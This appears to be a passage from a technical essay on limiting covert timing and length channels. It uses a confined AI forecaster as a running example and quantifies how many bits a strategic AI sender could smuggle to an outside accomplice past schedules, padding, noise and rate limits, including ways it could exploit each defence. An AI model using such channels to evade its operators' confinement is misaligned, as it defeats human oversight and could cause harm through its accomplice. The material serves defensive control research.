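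With *k* buckets and *n* runs, each count in the tally lies between 0 and *n*. There are therefore at most (*n* + 1)^*k* tallies, which gives a bound of

*k* · log₂(*n* + 1) bits.

For four buckets and 1,000 runs, this is about 40 bits. The counts must add up to *n*, so the last one follows from the others. *Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks* (Doychev, 2016) therefore uses the tighter bound (*k* − 1) · log₂(*n* + 1), or about 30 bits. The exact number of tallies is 167,668,501, or 27.3 bits.

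Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, showed that blinding without bucketing slows the leak but that the attacker eventually learns the whole secret. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved that with both measures in place, any semantically secure public-key system (one whose encrypted messages reveal nothing useful about their content to a realistic attacker) stays semantically secure when attackers can also measure its timing.

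An encryption program can even compensate for what still leaks. For a class of attacks on keys based on discrete logarithms, Doychev bounds the chance of success by

*m*² (*n* + 1)^(*k* − 1) / *q*,

where *m* is the number of computing steps the attacker takes and *q* is the largest prime factor of the size of the mathematical group that the system uses. Timing multiplies the bound by (*n* + 1)^(*k* − 1), so making *q* about 30 bits longer cancels the effect of four buckets and 1,000 measurements. Doychev tested this on a widely used implementation of ElGamal encryption and found settings in which a longer key with a small leak ran faster than a constant-time program of equal security. For a confined AI there is no key to lengthen. If thirty bits are enough for its message, the message gets out.

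The tally argument also fails for a confined AI, because a strategic sender decides which bucket each answer falls into. It can use the order as a code, and four buckets then allow 4¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. In general the bound becomes

*n* · log₂ *k* bits,

which is 2,000 bits in this case instead of about 40. At that rate a 512-bit key needs 256 answers.

This larger number is still a firm limit. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) uses a standard rule of information theory to show that an attacker who adapts each query to earlier results still can't learn more than the number of queries times the capacity per query. The same reasoning applies to a sender that adapts its delays.

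An honest program can also leak at the full rate if it doesn't use blinding. Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, give a program that always returns the same answer but runs longer when the bit of its secret that the attacker chooses is 1. The attacker recovers an *n*-bit secret in *n* queries, even with only two buckets.

Bucketing helps more with the paper's other example, a login check that stops at the first wrong bit of a password. Without buckets, an attacker can find a 64-bit password in 64 guesses, because each running time shows how many leading bits were right. With four buckets, the attacker needs at least about 65,000 guesses to be sure of finding it, because the timing shows only how many leading 16-bit blocks were right.

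Terauchi and Antonopoulos prove that bucketing is safe for programs whose timing may depend on the secret but not on the attacker's input, provided the answers themselves are safe. Every query then falls in the same bucket, so the attacker learns nothing more by repeating a query. A forecaster can't meet this condition, because some questions are harder than others.

### A schedule that only slows down

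Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, keep the small bound without trusting the program. They put a mitigator between the program and the outside world. It predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them on that schedule, switching to a new schedule if an output misses its slot. They show that such mitigators can meet any chosen limit on the leak, though this reduces performance.

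The forecaster, for example, has four release times. It starts by releasing every answer after 7.5 minutes. If an answer isn't ready by then, it waits until minute 15, and every later answer also waits at least 15 minutes. Each further miss doubles the delay, to 30 and then 60 minutes, and the delay never decreases. At 60 minutes the "undetermined" rule applies.

An observer now sees a series of delays that never decreases, such as 7.5, 7.5, 15, 15, 60. The number of answers at each delay determines the whole series, so there are exactly as many possible series as there were tallies, 167,668,501. The forecaster's timing therefore carries at most 27.3 bits over 1,000 answers. Blinding makes the order uninformative by keeping an honest program's timing random, whereas the one-way schedule leaves the program no choice of order.

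The method also works when nobody knows how long the slowest computation will take, by repeatedly doubling the delay. In *New methods for controlling timing channels*, Myers calls each period without a miss an epoch and counts the possibilities epoch by epoch.

1. Within an epoch the observer can predict every release. The only news is how many outputs appear before the epoch ends. If there are at most *M* outputs in all, that number has at most *M* + 1 values.
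2. Over *N* epochs there are at most (*M* + 1)^*N* possibilities, or *N* · log₂(*M* + 1) bits.
3. An epoch can't end in a miss until at least one output has been due. The gaps double, so the first *N* − 1 epochs last at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*N* − 2) = 2^(*N* − 1) − 1 seconds. After *T* seconds, *N* is therefore at most log₂(*T* + 1) + 1.
4. *M* can't exceed *T*, because no more than one output leaves per second. The leak is at most (log₂(*T* + 1) + 1) · log₂(*T* + 1) bits.

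The leak is polylogarithmic, growing roughly with the square of the logarithm of the running time. It is less than 650 bits after a year and less than 830 after ten. A program that could signal freely at one bit a second would send about 31.5 million bits in the first year.

These steps hold even if the program is dishonest, because the count already includes every choice a strategic sender could make about when to miss. But the mitigator has to make its predictions from public information. If it used the forecaster's own estimate of how long the next question would take, the forecaster could put a message in that estimate.

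The bound covers the whole run, but the forecaster can use much of it early. The four-step schedule already allows 2,925 series, or 11.5 bits, in the first 24 answers.

The forecaster can also slow the service permanently. If it stalls on the first question until minute 60, every later answer also takes an hour, and the job lasts 1,000 hours. This delay affects the world even if nobody decodes anything, for instance if a decision depends on having the forecasts by Friday. An honest forecaster causes nearly the same delay. If the hard questions are scattered at random, only about nine easy ones come before the first hard one on average, so the job takes about 992 hours, almost as long as with fixed one-hour slots.

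Myers's slides describe a partial remedy that lets the mitigator start a faster schedule as long as the total number of epochs stays within a budget. Each restart gives the sender new choices. If the forecaster's operators return to 7.5 minutes every Monday, the limit over the six weeks rises from 27 bits to about 118. Restarting before every question would return the limit to the full 2,000 bits.

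It costs less to sort the questions beforehand. Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, give each publicly known type of request its own prediction. If a miss slowed every type, one irregular type would hold up the rest, and if it slowed only its own type, the leak would grow in proportion to the number of types. They compromise by allowing each type a few misses that slow only itself. Once a type has used up its allowance, its delay depends on the total number of misses across all types. With *R* types, *l* permitted misses and a longest running time *T*, the leak over *M* requests is at most

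log₂(*M* + 1) · ((*R* − 1)(*l* + 1) + log₂(*T* + 1) + 1) bits.

They tested this on a web page that needed 49 requests, allowing five misses per type and a maximum running time of 300 seconds. Grouping the requests into two types, by host alone, made the page take almost three times as long to load. Grouping them into seven types, by host and kind of file, added about 30% to the loading time and leaked at most 850 bits over 100,000 requests. Treating every address as its own type was no faster, and by their formula it could leak up to about 4,900 bits.

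If the forecaster's operators can tell easy questions from hard ones, they don't need the ratchet. They release easy answers at 7.5 minutes and hard ones at 60, and send "undetermined" if the forecaster misses the deadline. The operators' label determines the release time, so the forecaster can't use that time to signal. But a question that looks easy and turns out to be hard never gets an answer.

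| When answers leave | Hours for 1,000 questions, honest forecaster | Bits a strategic sender can put in the timing, at most |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as they are ready | 158 | 11,814 |
| At 7.5, 15, 30 or 60 minutes | 213 | 2,000 |
| At the same four times, never speeding up again | about 992 | 27 |
| Always at 60 minutes | 1,000 | 0 |
| At 7.5 or 60 minutes, as the operators decide beforehand | 213 | 0 |

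### Extensions to language-model services

*Isonomy* builds on predictive mitigation but gives each request its own release time. When stored work speeds up a request, the system estimates when the reply would have been ready without that work and holds it until about then. The proof compares the fast and slow versions of a request under the same scheduled release. An observer can tell them apart only if at least one misses the scheduled time, so the chance of a miss limits how much leaks. In Sun and Xiao's tests, an attacker's advantage over guessing, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from as much as 0.98 to 0.07 or less.

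This avoids making everybody wait for one late release time, but it depends on an honest service. Sun and Xiao can estimate the missing delay because the time a processor needs for a batch of text follows closely from the amount of text in it. There is no similar way to estimate how long a forecaster would have thought about a question if it had not been sending a message. A strategic sender can also miss the schedule whenever it likes, and then a bound based on the chance of a miss places no limit on what it can reveal.

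*Mirage* defends against an attacker who guesses how somebody else's private prompt continues and times the replies to see which guess matches stored work. In its main configuration, the system answers one guess under each sensitive opening at normal speed, then delays later fast replies to roughly the 97th percentile of slow reply times. It holds about 97% of the slow replies until the same moment and sends the rest when they are ready. If several guesses arrive together, the system sends the replies in random order, which removes the information in their order, much as blinding does.

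In an honest service, something like a busy processor causes those late replies. A strategic sender could choose how late to reply, and nothing in *Mirage* would slow it down afterwards. The delays are also temporary. With the default settings, the service returns to normal speed after two quick guesses once about 138 seconds have passed without another. Yan and Zhang recommend choosing this period so that the stored text will probably be gone when it ends. A confined AI could wait out the period because its message doesn't expire.

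### Padding lengths

The same counting works for lengths. Suppose that an AI's answers have between 1 and 4,096 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. An eavesdropper on the encrypted line can see 4,096 possible lengths, which carry 12 bits. If software outside the AI adds filler to bring each answer up to the next power of two, only 13 lengths remain (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 4,096), which carry 3.7 bits. The padding always less than doubles an answer's length, and the worst case is an answer of 2,049 tokens, which becomes 4,096. If all the original lengths are equally common, the padding adds about a third on average.

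Padding to powers of two works well because the number of sizes grows slowly with the maximum answer length. If answers could run to nearly 17 million tokens, there would be 25 sizes, so the size would reveal at most 4.6 bits.

*Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2018) presents Padmé, a scheme that adds less filler than rounding up to a power of two. Padmé rounds a length up so that only its first few binary digits can vary. Between 2,048 and 4,096 the permitted sizes are 128 apart, so 2,049 becomes 2,176 instead of 4,096. The filler is always less than 12% of the original length, and Padmé leaks at most twice as much as rounding to powers of two.

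| Permitted lengths | Number of sizes | Bits per answer, at most | Added length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every length from 1 to 4,096 | 4,096 | 12 | none |
| Padmé | 108 | 6.8 | under 12% |
| Powers of two | 13 | 3.7 | under 100% |
| 4,096 only | 1 | 0 | up to 4,095 tokens |

These schemes work well against accidental leaks, particularly when someone sends only a few messages. A strategic sender with a partner watching the connection can use the full capacity every time, which over 1,000 answers is about 3,700 bits with powers of two and 6,800 with Padmé. A one-way rule, under which the padded size may grow to the next power of two but never shrink, would again help, lowering the limit to about 91 bits. The drawback is also the same as before, because a single answer of 4,096 tokens makes every later message that long. Padding the forecaster's three short words to twelve characters each adds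 almost no data, but a system that usually writes 100 tokens would have to send 32 times as much with a single size as with powers of two.

Operators also have to pad everything that varies with the length. *OTRO* (2026) hides which memory locations a program reads while it splits a prompt into tokens. An observer can still see the prompt's length in bytes and the total number of memory accesses. In the test data, identifying a prompt took 14.29 bits. The length alone revealed 8.75 of them, and the number of accesses revealed another 3.94. Rounding up the number of accesses removed almost all of the 3.94 bits, but coarser rounding hid almost nothing more because the prompt's length was still visible.

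## Proofs about added noise and rate limits

Fixed schedules and padding reduce the number of signals an observer can see, whereas noise leaves every signal possible but makes them harder to tell apart. For example, a buffer could hold each of the forecaster's answers for a random extra time, so nobody outside knows exactly when the forecaster finished.

Lampson pointed out in 1973 that a confined program can send a message through its effect on a shared computer's speed, even if noise from other activity nearly hides that effect. As long as the effect isn't zero, a suitable code can make the message reliable, though sending it may take a very long time.

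Bob Mullen, who worked with Multics, demonstrated this in about 1976. According to a recollection on Multicians, a website about Multics, a colleague had told Mullen that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen showed the colleague two programs running on an MIT machine under its usual load. Text typed into the first came out of the second a few seconds later. The first program either read certain pages of a public file or left them alone, and the second timed its own reads of those pages to see whether they were already in memory. Mullen's simple code sometimes lost a letter and printed an X. An error-correcting code could have fixed those errors by sending a little more slowly.

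### How much a random delay hides

Suppose the forecaster signals by answering either promptly or *A* seconds later. The buffer then adds a random delay from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ seconds. The capacity follows in three steps.

1. Measured from the midpoint, the signal is either +*A*/2 or −*A*/2, so its variance is at most *A*²/4. No other choice of delays within a range of *A* seconds can have a larger variance.
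2. Shannon's formula for Gaussian noise then limits the capacity to ½ ln(1 + *A*²/4σ²) nats per answer. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.
3. If σ is much larger than *A*, the logarithm of 1 + *x* is almost equal to *x*, so the capacity is about *A*²/(8σ²) nats per answer.

With *A* = 1 second and σ = 10 seconds, each answer carries 1/800 of a nat, and 1,000 answers carry about 1.8 bits. The forecaster could use this capacity by delaying either all 1,000 answers or none. Averaging 1,000 delays reduces the noise from 10 seconds to about 0.3 seconds, so a partner who knows the usual average could tell which the forecaster had chosen about 94% of the time.

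Doubling the spread of the added noise cuts the leak to a quarter, but the leak still grows in proportion to the number of answers. Under the one-way schedule, it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

The formula depends on the ratio of *A* to σ. If the forecaster can delay an answer by an hour instead of a second, the same protection needs a spread of ten hours instead of ten seconds. Noise therefore helps only if something else limits the delay, because otherwise the forecaster can overcome any fixed amount of noise by waiting longer.

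The average wait has to be several times longer than the spread, because a buffer can't release an answer before it exists. With a spread of ten hours and an average wait of thirty, about one draw in 740 would give a negative delay. The buffer would have to send those answers at once, which would reveal exactly when the forecaster finished. Over 1,000 answers, this could leak about 16 bits, far more than the 1.8 bits that get through the noise. An average wait of five spreads, or fifty hours, makes the extra leak negligible.

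The table compares the options for a forecaster that can finish at any second of the hour.

| What the buffer does | Added wait per answer | Timing bits over 1,000 answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 11,814 |
| Adds noise with a spread of 1 minute | 5 minutes on average | 4,908 |
| Adds noise with a spread of 10 minutes | 50 minutes on average | 1,661 |
| Adds noise with a spread of 1 hour | 5 hours on average | 161 |
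| Adds noise with a spread of 10 hours | 50 hours on average | 1.8 |
| Releases every answer at the end of the hour | up to 1 hour | 0 |

Adding noise would require an average wait of about thirteen hours to match the one-way schedule's limit of 27 bits. The forecaster can work on later questions while earlier answers are held, so the delays need not reduce the number of answers per day. But if each question depends on the previous answer, 1,000 questions at fifty hours each would take almost six years.

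Noise works much better when it is added to a fixed schedule. A forecaster could cause any of eight small delays in each answer by keeping a shared processor busy, which would carry 3,000 bits over 1,000 answers. If those delays span 10 milliseconds, adding random delays with a spread of 100 milliseconds cuts the total to 1.8 bits, and the buffer needs to add only half a second to each wait.

### When noise can close a channel

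Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity*, a paper from 1987, describes a case in which noise removes a channel completely. A machine has a single switch, and every command from any user flips it. The sender either flips the switch or leaves it alone, and the receiver then looks at it. Other users may also have flipped it in the meantime. If *q* is the probability that they flipped it an even number of times, the capacity in bits per look is

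1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.5 this is zero, because the switch is equally likely to be up or down whatever the sender did. At *q* = 0.49 it is about 0.0003 bits. For it to be zero, the other users must also act independently of the sender, and the receiver must neither know nor control what they do.

Many operating systems, for example, number programs in the order in which they start, so a sender can signal by either starting or not starting a program between two that the receiver starts. The receiver reads the signal by checking whether its two programs have consecutive numbers. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, puts this channel's rate at 10 to 500 bits a second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can make the rate negligible and disrupts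 almost nothing, since few programs need their numbers in order.

A random delay can't cancel the forecaster's timing the way a second flip undoes the first, because a second delay only adds to the first. A random release time can hide the finishing time completely only if it never comes before the latest moment the forecaster might finish, so randomness saves no time over a fixed schedule.

### Noise that affects only one signal

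In many timing channels, noise can make a short delay look long but can't make a long delay look short. *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) analyzes a receiver whose queries take a random time to come back, and its solution involves Wright's hypergeometric function. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) gives a much simpler formula for a common case.

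One of their examples is a processor that alternates between two queues of jobs. The receiver's job takes one time slot if the sender's queue is empty and two if it holds a job. The noise comes from an innocent program that shares the sender's queue. When the sender submits nothing, the receiver's job takes one slot with probability *p*. With probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the innocent program has submitted a job, and the receiver's job takes two slots.

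If the short time is *t*₁ and the long time is *t*₂, the capacity is log₂ *x* bits per unit of time, where *x* is the positive solution of

*x*^(−*t*₂) + *p* · *q*^(*q*/*p*) · *x*^(−*t*₁) = 1.

Without noise, the sender can transmit 0.69 bits per slot. If the innocent program spoils half of the short signals, the capacity falls to 0.18 bits per slot, and if it spoils nine tenths, to 0.028. The capacity reaches zero only when the program spoils all of them.

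The operators could create this noise themselves by submitting dummy jobs. At a noise rate of nine tenths, the receiver's job takes 1.9 slots on average even when the sender is silent. If the operators reserved the second slot permanently, every job would take 2 slots and the channel would be closed. The dummy jobs therefore add almost as much delay as closing the channel would, but only weaken it.

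The forecaster's buffer can have the same one-sided noise, depending on how it draws its random delays. A natural choice is the exponential distribution, which makes short delays the most common and never produces a negative one. Suppose the average delay is fifty hours, and the forecaster finishes either at the start of the hour or at the end. About 2% of the answers finished at the start are released within that hour, which reveals that they were early. Any later release gives the observer the same slight hint, whatever its exact time. The Z-channel formula, with equal times for both signals, gives a leak of about 11 bits over 1,000 answers. Gaussian noise with the same average wait leaks at most 1.8 bits, because it hardly ever produces a delay near its lower limit.

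### Timing through a queue

A forecaster that can wait as long as it likes can put any amount of information into a single delay. But sending more information this way requires longer delays, so the information sent per second can remain finite.

Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculated this rate for a queue with one server. The sender chooses when to put each packet into the queue. The server deals with one packet at a time and takes a random time over each, and the receiver sees only when packets leave. If the service times are exponential and the server can handle μ packets a second on average, the timing can carry

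μ/e nats per second,

where e is about 2.718. This is about 0.53 bits per average service time. No other distribution with the same average gives a lower capacity.

The factor of 1/e comes from a trade-off. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival* gives the capacity as λ ln(μ/λ) nats per second when λ packets arrive each second. If the sender submits few packets, the gap before each can carry a lot of information, but there are few gaps. If the sender submits packets almost as fast as the server can handle them, a queue builds up and the departure times mostly reflect the server's own randomness. The best rate is λ = μ/e, about 37% of what the server can handle, and each packet's timing then carries one nat.

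If the forecaster's answers pass through such a queue with an average service time of one hour, their timing could carry up to about 531 bits in 1,000 hours, while the forecaster sends only about 368 answers. This limit holds however precise the observer's clock is and however long the forecaster waits.

Operators can't do better with a more sophisticated random server. Sundaresan and Verdú (2000), in *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels*, show that a single decoding method achieves μ/e nats per second for every server whose service times have stable long-run statistics and an average of 1/μ. They also show that if a server deliberately jams the channel by adding time to each packet, the sender can still achieve 1/e nats per average total service time, so adding an hour to a one-hour average only halves the rate.

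A constant service time would be worse for the operators than a random one. If the server takes exactly an hour over every answer, answers that the forecaster submits 61 or 62 minutes apart come out with the same spacing. The hourly buffer avoids this by sending a message every hour whether or not the forecaster has supplied one. The queue sends nothing while it is empty, and the forecaster can choose how long it stays empty.

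A real partner would need a code that it can decode with reasonable effort. Sundaresan and Verdú (2000), in *Sequential decoding for the exponential server timing channel*, prove that such codes exist at half the capacity. The sender might also learn when each packet left and adjust the timing of later ones. Anantharam and Verdú prove that this feedback doesn't raise the capacity when service times are exponential. *Feedback Increases the Capacity of Queues with Bounded Service Times* (2023) shows that it does when service times have an upper limit. A real buffer would have such a limit, so its operators have a reason not to tell the forecaster when its answers went out.

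Counting only the content of the packets also underestimates how much information a queue can carry. *Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdu, 1994), an earlier conference paper, considers packets of one bit each and a server that handles μ packets a second. The capacity is higher than μ bits a second because the sender can also encode information in the packets' timing. With exponential service times, it is about 6% higher.

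### The NRL Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) faced a version of this problem when it wanted computers with ordinary data to send messages to computers with secret data. The sending computer, called Low, needs acknowledgements to know that its messages have arrived. But a Trojan horse in High, the receiving computer, could leak secrets through the timing of those acknowledgements.

Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz designed the NRL Pump, a trusted buffer between the two, in 1993. It works like this:

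1. Low sends a message, and the Pump stores it.
2. The Pump passes the message to High and records how long High takes to accept it.
3. The Pump acknowledges the message to Low after a random delay. The average of this delay follows a moving average of High's recent times.

A slow reply from High affects Low only through the moving average. If the average covers 30 messages, an extra minute on one message lengthens the next delays by an average of two seconds, and the randomness in the delays hides most of that. High can still signal to Low by changing its speed for a long time, so the Pump reduces the channel's capacity but doesn't eliminate it. Moskowitz and colleagues report that knowledge of this kind of noisy timing was very important in designing the Pump.

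The Pump adjusts the timing of its acknowledgements to High's speed so that Low doesn't fill the buffer faster than High can empty it. A fixed schedule would have to be slow enough for High at its slowest. The forecaster's operators can't copy the method directly, because the Pump can acknowledge a message before High has accepted it, but a buffer can't send a forecast before the forecaster has made it.

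### Blurring the receiver's clock

A receiver needs a clock to read a message from timing, so the designers of some operating systems tried to remove it. In 1975, Steven Lipner suggested giving each program only a virtual clock that depends solely on its own activity. If another program slows the machine, the virtual clock also slows, and the program cannot detect the delay. Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides, reports Lipner's main doubt, that users also have a sense of time from outside the system. Lipner concluded that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

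Wei-Ming Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation proposed a milder method, called fuzzy time, in 1991. Hu (1992) describes it as a collection of techniques that add noise to every clock a program can use. Digital built it into a secure operating system for its VAX computers.

The channel that worried Hu used the bus, the shared connection between a computer's processors and its memory. Gray explains in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* that the sender floods the bus with requests for a millisecond to send a 1, or leaves it alone for a millisecond to send a 0. The receiver constantly makes its own requests and measures how quickly they go through. This sends 1,000 bits a second.

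Under fuzzy time, the system holds back every event a program could use as a clock, such as a timer signal or a notice that a disk has finished reading. It delivers these events together at random moments, on average 20 milliseconds apart. The receiver therefore gets about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. Each processor also has its own random clock, so the sender can't tell when one of the receiver's readings ends and the next begins.

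Hu reported that less than ten bits a second remained. Gray learned that this figure came from an attack the developers had written and timed, so it shows only that the capacity is at least the rate their attack achieved. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of the system in which the channel carries roughly 50 bits a second. Gray tried to calculate the true capacity and couldn't, because the calculation has to find the best way of choosing among the possible patterns, and a tenth of a second of such signals allows 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

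Fuzzy time reduced the VAX system's processor throughput by only 5% to 6%. Gray points out that nobody had reported its effect on response times, and that it rules out programs that need an accurate clock. It also needs so many random numbers that the designers settled for a lower-quality source. An attacker who can predict the random clock can correct for it. The same is true of random delays that a buffer adds to a forecaster's answers, but releasing the answers on a fixed schedule works even if the attacker knows the schedule.

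Gray's alternative, probabilistic partitioning, doesn't use a fuzzy clock. A central clock ticks 100 times a second, and at each tick a random bit puts the bus into either a secure mode or an ordinary one. If the bus is always in the secure mode, the channel is closed. If it runs in the ordinary mode for one tick in ten, and each of those ticks can carry one bit, at most ten bits a second get out. Operators can calculate the trade-off between leakage and speed, which they can't do with fuzzy time.

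Web browsers later made their clocks less precise too, to stop a script on one page from using timing to learn what a user does on another. Kohlbrenner and Shacham made these coarsened clocks about a hundred times more precise, and built other clocks that work without reading the time from the browser. They then returned to the ideas behind fuzzy time, in which every source of timing counts as a possible clock.

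All these methods work only if the receiver runs inside the system. Someone observing the forecaster from outside can time it with a wristwatch, so blurring the computer's clocks doesn't protect against them.

### Rate limits and the Orange Book

If operators can't close a channel, they can limit how fast it leaks. The Orange Book's section on the subject, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, sets out three thresholds and the reasons for them:

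- It considers more than 100 bits a second high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. A system that leaks secrets as fast as an ordinary device can display them hardly deserves to be called secure.
- It accepts less than 1 bit a second in most settings, because many slow channels are a deep part of a system's design and slowing them further could be very expensive.
- Above 1 bit in ten seconds, it wants administrators to be able to audit the channel where possible, so that they can detect a serious leak.

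One bit a second adds up to about 4 megabytes in a year, enough for the plain text of several novels.

Gligor acknowledges that no specific policy justified these numbers and that the right limit depends on the secret. In one example, a system processes 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. At 10,000 bits a second, a spy would get only about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total, and would risk detection by keeping the channel open that long. In another example, a system uses 64-bit encryption keys that each last eight hours. At a tenth of a bit a second, a spy would have the key in less than eleven minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second, at which the key would expire before the spy had all of it.

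The forecaster can send about 0.0033 bits per second by choosing the second in which it answers. That is a thirtieth of the rate at which the Orange Book recommends auditing, but six answers are still enough to send one of Gligor's 64-bit keys two hours before the key expires.

Gligor also advises evaluators to calculate a channel's capacity as if there were no noise and no other programs running. Interference from other programs can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity, but an attacker can wait until those programs are idle. The capacities of parallel channels add up, so if operators limit the forecaster's timing and its power draw to one bit a day each, the two together can leak two bits a day.

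To keep rate limits from slowing ordinary use, Gligor suggests delaying only responses that legitimate programs rarely trigger. In one kind of channel, the sender fills up a shared table so that the receiver gets an error message when it tries to use the table. Delaying that error message slows the channel and hardly affects anyone else. This doesn't help with the forecaster, because the delayed responses would be its answers, which are what people want from it.

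Auditing also has limits. A sender can encrypt its message, so an auditor who finds the channel in use can't learn what leaked. An auditor generally can't distinguish a message from noise, and may not be able to tell whether a program was signalling or just doing its job. The forecaster's log of finishing times would look much the same whether the times reflected the difficulty of the questions or carried an encrypted message.

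A cap on the number of answers per day can increase how much each answer leaks. If the operators allow one answer a day but let the forecaster choose the second at which it is sent, the forecaster has 86,400 options instead of 3,600. The daily leak falls from about 284 bits to 16.4, but the leak over 1,000 answers rises from 11,814 bits to about 16,400. The cap is good protection for a key that expires after eight hours, but a message that stays useful for three years still leaks unless the operators also fix the time of each answer or limit the total number of answers.

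## Formal arguments about how much harm a few bits can do

Fixed schedules, noise and rate limits reduce how many bits leak, but a forecaster's operators care more about what those bits cause. A single "yes" can start a run on a bank. Some researchers have derived limits on harm from limits on bits, but another has argued that those limits on harm often give little assurance when the sender is strategic.

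### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle. They pessimistically assume that at least one message an oracle could write would get it released, and that the oracle will send that message if it can. So the operators prepare a list of answers in advance, leaving out any that might be dangerous, and the oracle can only pick from that list. In the most extreme version, it answers one question with "yes" or "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would free it.

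For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter answers. The oracle must also optimize only for the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

The list helps define the question. If it contains the companies on a stock exchange, the question might be which company's shares will do best over the next week. The operators can set the reward at 1 if the oracle picks the best share, 0 if it picks the worst, and a value in between for the rest.

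Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it, because the operators read the answer before the outcome is settled. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. If investors rush to buy whatever share the oracle names, its answer determines which share does best. Choosing from a list of 1,024 companies allows 10 bits whether or not investors act on the answer, so the number of bits doesn't distinguish a good question from a bad one.

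### From bits to a probability of harm

Operators can read every entry on a list of 1,024 answers, but they can't tell what each answer would do on a particular day. The oracle may have information about the world that shows one of them to be dangerous. Elementary probability still limits the risk of harm.

Let *N* = 2^*b* be the number of outputs that people outside can tell apart, counting every combination of answer and signature. Let *p* be the probability that harm would follow if we replaced the oracle with a machine that picks one of these outputs at random.

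1. Each output *y* has some probability *h*(*y*) of leading to harm. Since *p* is the average of these *N* probabilities, they add up to *N* · *p*.
2. None of them is negative, so no single one can be larger than the total.
3. Even the most harmful output therefore leads to harm with probability at most *N* · *p* = 2^*b* · *p*.

An oracle reaches this limit if one output accounts for all the harm.

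Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a version for a sender that knows more than its operators. They study statistics, where an analyst who has already looked at the data may pick a hypothesis that fits it only by luck. For an oracle with *N* possible outputs, suppose that each output would cause harm with probability at most β if the operators fixed it in advance, where the probability reflects their uncertainty about the world. An oracle that knows the true state of the world and picks its output to match can then cause harm with probability at most *N* · β. The worst case is when every output is dangerous in different circumstances, because the probabilities then add.

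The table applies the limit with *p* set at one in a million for each whole set of outputs.

| What the sender controls | Distinguishable outputs | Probability of harm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer at a fixed time | 2 | 2 in a million |
| One three-way answer at a fixed time | 3 | 3 in a million |
| One choice from a list of 1,024, at a fixed time | 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| One three-way answer in any second of the hour | 10,800 | about 1 in 93 |
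| Twelve three-way answers at fixed times | 531,441 | about 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 three-way answers at fixed times | about 10⁴⁷⁷ | no limit |

For the forecaster with a thousand questions, the formula would give a useful limit only if *p* were below 10⁻⁴⁷⁷. Dwork and colleagues show that the numbers of possible outputs at each step are multiplied together even when each step depends on earlier results, so the operators can't improve the limit by choosing their questions as they go.

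Any variation left in the signature also multiplies the limit. With a single release time, the forecaster can give twelve answers before the limit exceeds 1 and becomes useless. With four possible release times it can give five, and if it can choose the exact second of release, it can give only one.

The operators also have to know *p*. They could try to measure it by sending out random answers, but they would need about three million trials without any harm to be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million. A thousand harmless trials would show only that *p* is probably below 0.3%. That would limit the chance of harm to about 0.9% for a single three-way answer, but would not limit it for a choice among 1,024.

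### An accomplice who is waiting for the message

In the calculation so far, the people outside react to whatever comes out. A harder case is an accomplice who wants to do damage and is waiting for instructions. A theorem from quantitative information flow, the study of how much programs reveal about their secrets, covers this case.

The theorem uses gain functions, an idea from *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012). A gain function *g*(*w*, *x*) is an adversary's payoff from action *w* when the secret is *x*. It can reward an exact guess, a near miss, or a correct guess about one property of the secret.

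Without a message, the accomplice takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Call that payoff *V*. With a message, the accomplice can choose a different action for each output *y*. If π(*x*) is the prior probability of secret *x*, and *C*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that *x* produces *y*, the expected payoff becomes

Σ_*y* max_*w* Σ_*x* π(*x*) *C*(*x*, *y*) *g*(*w*, *x*).

Now replace each *C*(*x*, *y*) with the largest value it has for that *y* under any secret. As long as no payoff is negative, this can't lower the total, and the result is

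*V* · Σ_*y* max_*x* *C*(*x*, *y*).

The logarithm of the sum in the last expression is the channel's min-capacity. Each term is at most 1, so with *N* outputs the min-capacity is at most log₂ *N*. A message of *b* bits therefore multiplies the accomplice's expected payoff by at most 2^*b*, whatever the accomplice wants or already believes.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues call this result the Miracle Theorem in a later paper, *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. They extend it to secrets that the program never handled but that correlate with data it did handle. For example, someone's favourite dish may be harmless information today but reveal a disease once medical researchers find a link between the two. The channel's min-capacity also limits how much leaks about these secrets.

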